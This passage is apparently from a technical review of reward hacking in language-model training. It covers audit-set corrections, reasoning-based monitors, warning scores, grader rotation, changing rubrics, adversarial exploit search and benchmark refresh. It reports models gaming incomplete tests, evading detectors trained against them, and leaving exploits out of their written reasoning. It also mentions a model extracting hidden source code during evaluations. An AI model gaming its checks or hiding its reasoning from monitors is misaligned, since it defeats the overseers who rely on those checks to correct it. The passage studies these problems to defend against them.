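A small calculation shows how a penalty on one feature can affect another. Suppose that length and confidence each have a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy and a correlation of −0.6, because longer responses contain more caveats. The reward model adds 1 point per unit of length and 0.6 per unit of confidence. If both features are normally distributed and the KL penalty has a strength of 1, training changes average confidence by

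0.6 + (−0.6 × 1) = 0.

The reward for length exactly cancels the reward for confidence. If the developer removes the reward for length, average confidence rises by 0.6. The reward model rewarded confidence all along, but this had no visible effect until the correction.

Developers often check a correction on a fixed set of responses, called an audit set. Many corrections estimate how strongly the reward depends on length in that set and subtract the effect, so the corrected reward passes a test for length bias there by construction. The policy then writes different responses, in which the relationships between features may have changed.

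Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only on the audit set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature or lowers true quality. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every response in the set. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on such corrections reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart.

They recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward, from at least two starting policies, and examining the resulting responses. The developer should measure correctness and several other features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. In their theory, these measurements are enough to tell the outcomes apart, provided that they include the feature the pressure moves to. A monitor that labels responses from every checkpoint already samples from the right distribution, but with a few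 dozen labels it may miss a small fall in quality that an automatic measure of confidence would help to explain.

### Signals that need few labels

Some monitors look for signs of gaming in how a model reaches its answer, which reduces the need for trusted labels. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* that a model usually exploits a loophole because doing so is easier than solving the task. Their method, TRACE, cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately and measures the average reward at each cut-off.

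Suppose an honest model earns average rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 after a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its reasoning. A model that has found a hint containing the answer might earn 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Their final rewards are equal, but the averages across the four points are 0.40 and 0.88. In the researchers' mathematics tests, TRACE did more than 65% better than a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. In their programming tests, it did more than 30% better than a 32-billion-parameter model that did the same. It also found loopholes that the researchers had not specified in advance.

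An easy problem would produce the same pattern as a loophole, so the measure is most informative when the developer compares a model with its earlier checkpoints on the same problems. A sudden fall in the reasoning needed for many hard problems is worth investigating. The measure would probably miss an exploit that takes as much reasoning as a legitimate solution.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for an earlier sign, the policy's growing ability to predict what its grader will accept. They trained models with GRPO on programming problems, using incomplete tests with three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed these tests but failed the full ones, and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it and how it might exploit them. Two other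 language models graded the answers. The warning score was the share of programs for which all three answers scored at least 4 out of 5.

In the main experiment, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the warning score passed 0.35 at about step 124, and sustained gaming began at about step 164. The researchers defined sustained gaming as gaming in at least 25% of responses at two consecutive evaluations. The score also predicted later gaming better than current behaviour alone. Checkpoints with less than 5% gaming but a high score averaged 37% gaming 20 steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints with 15–30% gaming but a low score.

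The researchers chose the threshold of 0.35 to describe these runs, so a developer could not count on a 40-step warning in other runs. The method also needs labelled examples of programs that exploit the tests. A developer can reuse them at every checkpoint, which limits the extra work, but has to know something about the loopholes to collect them.

A later part of the experiment suggests that monitoring should continue after gaming stops. At about step 180, when 40% of responses were exploits, the researchers switched one copy of the model to the full tests. Exploits fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the warning score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the incomplete tests, and sustained gaming returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Just before the switch back, a monitor that checked only current responses would have found few exploits,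 although the model could still recognise them.

### Keeping the monitor out of training

All these signals become less reliable once the policy trains on them. If a developer subtracts a detector's output from the reward, the detector becomes part of the proxy score, and Wong and colleagues found that the policy can learn to evade it.

The mitigation experiment of Akter and colleagues has this weakness, because flagged responses lost part of their score. The researchers tested evasion separately by fine-tuning models that were given a description of the stress test and told to keep gaming without failing it. Precision fell from 74.2% to 65.9% and recall from 78.6% to 68.7%. Adding the other detectors and a judge with a more robust prompt brought precision to 78.1% and recall to 74.3%. Long training directly against the detectors would be a harder test, since the policy could learn from every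 response that escaped detection.

Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning is particularly fragile. A penalty for writing about cheating could teach the model to stop writing about it and continue cheating. Beigi and colleagues found omissions even when the reward depended only on test results. In about a third of the cases where direct questions revealed that the model recognised an exploit, its reasoning didn't mention it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats monitorability as a separate property to measure. Monitorability is how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and the company evaluates it during training and again before deployment.

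A developer who needs trusted labels both to correct rewards and to monitor training can divide them at random between the two uses. Using different people or verifiers for each set is safer still, because if the policy learns to exploit a blind spot in the labels that correct its rewards, monitoring labels from the same source will not reveal the problem.

Using the monitor to choose when to stop also introduces a small bias. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the developer labels 50 responses from each. The checkpoint with the highest measured average will seem about 0.22 better than it is, for the same reason that the winner of best-of-K is worse than its score suggests. Labelling a new sample from the chosen checkpoint gives an estimate without this bias.

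## Rotating and renewing the criteria

A developer who finds that a policy is gaming its grader can change what the grader rewards. They can rotate graders or criteria by drawing them at random from a fixed set, or hide some of the criteria. They can also renew the criteria by writing new ones or training new graders in response to the policy's latest outputs. Rotation adds little protection because it usually works like averaging the same graders. Renewal can do more because new criteria can contain information that the old ones lacked.

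### Rotation as averaging over time

Suppose a developer has n graders and picks one at random for each training step. In basic reinforcement learning, each response y pushes the model's weights in the direction that makes y more likely, written ∇log π(y), in proportion to its reward. If grader i gives y the reward Rᵢ(y), the average update is

(1/n)(E[R₁(y)∇log π(y)] + … + E[Rₙ(y)∇log π(y)]) = E[R̄(y)∇log π(y)],

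where R̄ is the mean of the n scores. On average, rotation therefore pushes the policy in the same direction as training on the mean score. It also adds noise. If gᵢ is the average update under grader i and ḡ is the mean of these updates, the extra variance is the average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖². With small steps, most of this noise cancels over a long run.

Rotation uses less compute than an ensemble because it needs only one grader per response, but it has the same weaknesses as averaging the graders' scores. An error that all the graders share is present whichever one the developer draws. Errors that only some graders make can also be exploited. In the earlier table of three responses, the trick would earn 10 on two steps in five and −1 on the rest. Its average would still be the highest, so training would favour it, as it would with the mean. Taking the minimum score or penalising variance would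 reject the trick, but both methods need every grader's score for the same response.

### When rotation differs from averaging

Best-of-K selection doesn't benefit from rotation, because it has no later steps in which errors could cancel. If the developer picks one of five graders at random for each prompt, that grader's scores alone determine the winner. In the worked example with 32 candidates and ρ = 0.4, the winner's true quality averages 1.46, the same as with a single fixed grader. Selecting by the mean score of all five graders raises it to 1.68.

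Rotation also differs from averaging in GRPO because GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 15 responses in a group of 16 get 0 from every grader, and the other contains a trick that earns 10 from one grader and −1 from the other four. Its mean score is 1.2, which gives it an advantage of +3.75 under averaging. Under rotation, its advantage is +3.75 on one step in five and −3.75 on the other four, for an average of −2.25. The division removes the size of each score, so the average advantage here depends only on how many graders score the response above or below the rest of the group.

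Voting helps here but can also do harm. If three graders give a response 0.1 and two give it −10, the mean score is −3.94 and training on the mean discourages the response. Rotation gives it an average advantage of +0.75, which encourages it. In real groups, the other responses' scores also vary, so the effect is usually weaker.

The equivalence also fails if the developer keeps each grader for a long time, because the policy can thoroughly learn a trick that fools one grader before the next grader arrives. If the policy uses the trick in 99.9% of responses, only 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a response without it. The other groups contain no honest response to reinforce, so a grader that rejects the trick has little effect. The last grader in the sequence also has the most influence on the final policy.

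Finally, the policy must not be able to predict which grader will score its output. If one grader always scores mathematics and another always scores essays, the policy can learn to exploit each one separately.

### Hidden and random incentives in economics

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exams with police patrols that deter speeding to study when people should know exactly what will be tested or rewarded. The best rule depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. For students who find learning hard, Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated by announcing exactly what the test requires.

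For example, suppose a course has 100 topics, the exam covers 20 of them, and knowing a tested topic is worth 5 points to a student. If the exam's topics are secret, learning any one topic is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 point on average. The table shows how many topics a student learns if each takes effort equivalent to 0.5 or 2 points.

| Cost of learning a topic | Secret topics | Announced topics |
|---|---|---|
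| 0.5 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |

Keeping a test secret makes a student learn the whole course only if the chance of being tested, multiplied by the reward, exceeds the effort of learning. Otherwise, the student gives up. The same reasoning gives the break-even audit rate.

Random rewards can also discourage people from concentrating on whatever is easiest. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier, while the employer does not. Under an opaque scheme, the worker doesn't know which task will earn more.

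For example, suppose a worker has 10 hours and the employer will pay one unit per hour for only one of two tasks, chosen at random after the work is done. Spending all 10 hours on the easier task earns either 10 or nothing. Dividing the time equally earns 5 for certain. Both choices earn 5 on average, but a worker who dislikes risk has a reason to divide the time.

Even with this protection, the worker may still favour one task and accept some risk if that task is much easier. According to a working version of the paper, opaque schemes lead to more balanced effort but impose more risk for each unit of total effort. The employer may have to pay more to make up for that risk. *Opaque Contracts* (2023) also finds that uncertainty about pay makes risk-averse workers choose a lower level of effort. But Ederer and colleagues identify conditions in which opaque schemes do better than transparent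 ones and eliminate all the losses caused by the worker's private knowledge.

The benefit also depends on the kind of gaming. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) models people who exploit the rules of a classification to look better than they are. In this model, randomising the order of the tests never helps to deter them. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, reports mixed results for classifiers that judge people who can change their own data. Braverman and Garg showed in 2020 that the most accurate rule may have to be random. Other researchers found that hiding a rule can either increase or reduce its errors compared with publishing it, and they call this difference the "price of opacity".

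### What hiding criteria does to a trained policy

The argument for random pay assumes that the worker dislikes risk. A worker who cared only about average pay would spend all 10 hours on the easier task. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy on average reward and does not make it averse to risk, so the policy behaves more like that worker. This also shows why rotation amounts to averaging.

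Lazear's argument applies more directly. If a developer scores each response on a random fifth of the criteria and gives no reward for the others, the average reward is a fifth of what the full set would give. With a fixed KL penalty, this has the same effect as making the penalty five times as strong, so the policy changes less. The developer can avoid this by multiplying the rewards by five, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation does something similar.

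If a criterion affects the reward, the policy can learn to satisfy it by trial and error, even if the criterion never appears in the prompt. Secrecy is more useful against a model that can find the criteria while it works, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted hidden source code during METR's tests. A criterion stays hidden from training only if the developer keeps it out of the reward and doesn't repeatedly use it to choose between checkpoints. The developer can then use it to detect gaming, but not to correct the policy's behaviour.

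### Retraining the reward model on new responses

The most direct way to add information is to collect new labels on the policy's current responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Each round had three steps:

1. The latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the better response in each pair.
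2. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main experiments.
3. They optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. Each round restarted from the original policy, and by the fourth the gold score stayed positive even at high divergences. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the improvement slowed after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained after four.

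Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. By the fourth round, this meant about 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so the extra data probably explains part of the advantage. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round's model. The amount of data was the same, so the improvement must have come from the source of the responses. Labelling the optimised policy's responses gives the new reward model training data on cases the previous one scored wrongly.

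Keeping the old reward models was less useful than keeping their data. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or weights of all the reward models so far was no better overall than using the latest one. With 160-million-parameter models, using either the average or the minimum score worked almost as well as pooling the data.

The researchers also found that results were most reliable when each round started from the original policy. When they continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights brought steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. A better grader may therefore fail to correct a policy that already depends on an exploit. Returning to an earlier policy avoids this but discards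 what the policy has learned since.

### Rubrics that change during training

A developer can add a criterion to a rubric by writing one sentence, and a judge can apply it immediately, whereas retraining a reward model takes many labels. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used changing rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches for sources and writes long, cited answers. Each question has its own rubric, and a response is graded 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The response's score is the weighted sum of these grades divided by the sum of the positive weights.

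Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes a set of permanent criteria from the results. During training, the rubric changes as follows:

1. The policy writes several responses to the question.
2. The language model compares them and writes new criteria. Some reward useful information that the existing rubric misses, and others penalise bad behaviour, such as copying sources word for word to improve citation scores.
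3. A judge grades the responses on the rubric, and the policy trains on the scores.
4. The system removes any added criterion on which all the responses got the same grade. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their grades and keeps a fixed number from the top.

Training without the added criteria produced an average score on three benchmarks up to 2 points lower than training with them, and the gap grew as training continued. This is a modest part of the total gain from reinforcement learning, which raised the final model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6.

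The source of the criteria mattered too. In a shorter test with rubrics that did not change, training with criteria written after a web search raised the model's average score from 54.7 to 56.7, compared with 55.6 for criteria written without a search and 54.8 for a single general rubric. Shao and colleagues also replaced the GPT-4.1 models that wrote and applied the criteria with Qwen3-8B, the model from which they had built the policy. The gain after 1,000 steps was then 4.4 points instead of 5.7. New criteria therefore don't have to come from a stronger model, provided that their author has information the policy lacked when it wrote its answer, such as search results and other responses to compare.

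*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) started with rubrics written by people. At each training step, OpenAI's o3-mini compared eight pairs of responses to each prompt and turned the differences into about eight additional criteria. One response in each pair came from the current policy and the other from either the initial policy or the previous step's policy. The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct after training on general requests. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use judges to compare responses, and the length-controlled rate corrects for judges' preference for long answers.

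| Training criteria | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human rubrics only | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Plus comparisons with initial policy | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| Plus comparisons with previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

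Comparing current responses with those of the previous step raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points over human rubrics alone, but it raised the length-controlled win rate by only 2.4 points. A fixed list of general criteria did almost as well on the length-controlled measure. The gains were also small in science (up to 1.9 points on GPQA) and mathematics (up to 0.6 points on GSM8K).

This method can easily miss a trick that appears in both of the responses being compared, because the researchers told o3-mini to base each criterion on the responses and not on its own knowledge. Current responses will usually share their tricks with responses from the previous step, but often not with those from the initial policy. This may be why comparisons with the initial policy gave the better length-controlled result, although the difference is only 1.1 points.

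Both papers measured success mainly through judges' scores on benchmarks, so they provide only indirect evidence that changing rubrics reduces gaming. Defences against gaming are still needed. The rubric experiment described earlier used a deliberately planted bonus, but Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies learned to praise their own answers without one.

### New criteria can be wrong

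Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria and that the rubric contains only some of them. If the missing criteria have weights with absolute values that add up to m, the rubric's score differs from true quality by at most m on any response. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average update then differs from the ideal one by at most

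m × √E[‖∇log π(y)‖²].

Each true criterion the developer adds reduces m and so tightens the bound, but the argument assumes that every added criterion is real and correctly weighted. If the rubric also contains false criteria with total weight f, the same reasoning gives a bound with m + f in place of m.

Suppose the missing criteria have a total weight of 10, and a model proposes eight new ones with a weight of 1 each. If six are real, the limit falls from 10 to 4 + 2 = 6. If only three are real, it rises to 7 + 5 = 12. One criterion the method produced was to reward responses that avoid "any process that can't be reproduced without modern technology". This may suit a few prompts but would be a bad rule for most. Developers should therefore check a sample of new criteria against trusted labels, as they would check a new grader.

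A grader and a policy can also adapt to each other without improving. In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn that this often stabilises blind spots instead of removing them. The risk is probably highest when the same model writes the criteria, applies them and supplies the starting policy.

### Training one model to find exploits

The methods so far can catch an exploit only after the policy produces it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead trained one model, the Hacker, to look for exploits in a fixed reward model. A second network, the Auditor, learned to recognise them from the reward model's internal activations. The Auditor estimates the probability A that a response is genuine and, despite its name, doesn't supply trusted labels.

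The Hacker earns the reward model's score plus a term that increases with A, so it does best by finding exploits that the Auditor misses. The Auditor learns from preferred responses in the original data, which the researchers checked against measures of the task, and from suspicious responses by the Hacker. To decide which responses are suspicious, the researchers multiply two quantities:

- G measures how far the response outscores the preferred one, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected responses.
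- 1 − C measures how much the response's direction in the activations differs from the direction that leads from the rejected response to the preferred one. C is the cosine of the angle between the two.

If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, then G is 2. The product G × (1 − C) is 1.6 when C = 0.2, which is suspicious, but only 0.2 when C = 0.9.

The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward model's score multiplied by A^γ, where γ sets the severity. In one test, the Auditor gave genuine responses an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, a genuine response with that average value would keep 79% of its score, and an exploit would keep 4%. The multiplication makes sense only for positive scores, because it would raise a negative score towards zero.

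The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the model gives in when a user disagrees with a correct answer. Test gaming is the share of programs that exploit visible tests, and "solved" is the share of problems solved when judged by held-out tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Test gaming | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
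| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward-model ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward multiplied by the Auditor's term | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The retrained reward model did better than the ensemble on all four measures, which suggests that a dedicated search for exploits provides useful new information. The Auditor reduced gaming further. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to its continuous checking during training, whereas retraining the reward model is a one-time repair. But the Auditor is also fixed during training, so a more likely reason is that it uses the reward model's activations, which contain information that the score leaves out. Even with the Auditor, test gaming was almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

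The Auditor's protection also depends on which exploits it was trained on. Its AUC is the probability that it rates a random genuine response above a random exploit, where 0.5 is chance. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or on excessive length had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77 on the other problem. The AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 between either of these and test gaming. Gaming spread more easily than the ability to detect it. Training the Hacker only on test gaming raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. A developer therefore can't assume that an Auditor trained on known exploits will recognise a new kind. The method also cannot correct faults in the preference data.

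### When dropped exploits return

Replacing old criteria can bring back old exploits. Removing a criterion removes the penalty for the trick it trained the policy to avoid, even though the criterion may seem useless because every response now passes it. This happened in the experiment described earlier that switched between full and incomplete tests, where gaming returned much faster than it had first appeared.

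The rule for removing criteria in *DR Tulu* can delete a criterion that is needed again later. Once every response to a question avoids copying, the copying criterion gives them all the same grade and the system deletes it. The deletion doesn't affect the current group, because the criterion changed every score equally. If copying returns, however, the language model has to detect it again and write a new criterion. A criterion for a rare exploit also ranks lower, because the ranking uses the standard deviation of each criterion's scores. In a group of 16, a yes-or-no criterion that flags one response has a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.50 for one that divides the group equally.

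The Hacker and Auditor experiment used a store of past exploits to reduce this problem. The Auditor trained on a mix of new responses and stored ones that it had failed to recognise. Wolf and colleagues kept old information by pooling preference data from every round. A developer who uses rubrics could similarly keep retired criteria and test each new checkpoint on them, even if they no longer affect its reward.

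### Refreshing benchmarks and comparing scores

Benchmarks need renewal too, because a model can become better at a fixed set of questions without becoming better at the task. Wang and colleagues list overfitting to benchmarks as a form of reward hacking. New questions make memorised answers useless, but they also make scores harder to compare over time.

A developer who plans to refresh a benchmark should keep earlier models available so that it can test old and new models on the same questions. Suppose model A scored 60% on last year's 500 questions and model B scores 60% on 500 new ones. If the developer runs A on the new questions and it scores 52%, B is 8 points better on the same test.

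Model A's fall from 60% to 52% could mean that the new questions are harder or that A had learned the old ones. A reference model that could not have seen the old questions helps separate these explanations. If its score falls only from 50% to 49%, difficulty seems to account for about 1 point of A's fall, and the other 7 may reflect exposure to the old set. But the standard error of that 7-point estimate could be as high as 4.4 points, because it combines four measured scores. Halving that error would take about 2,000 questions in each set. The estimate also assumes that the change in difficulty affects both models equally.

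Changing the criteria during training also makes rewards hard to compare over time. A response that meets 8 of 10 equally weighted criteria scores 0.80. If the developer adds five criteria with the same weight and the response fails them all, its score drops to 0.53. The training reward can therefore fall while the policy improves, or rise because the new criteria are easier. Rezaei and colleagues avoided this in their evaluation by scoring every checkpoint on a fixed set of human-written rubrics that contained none of the added criteria. Developers can do the same if they keep the fixed set out of training and its labels remain reliable for the responses the policy now writes.
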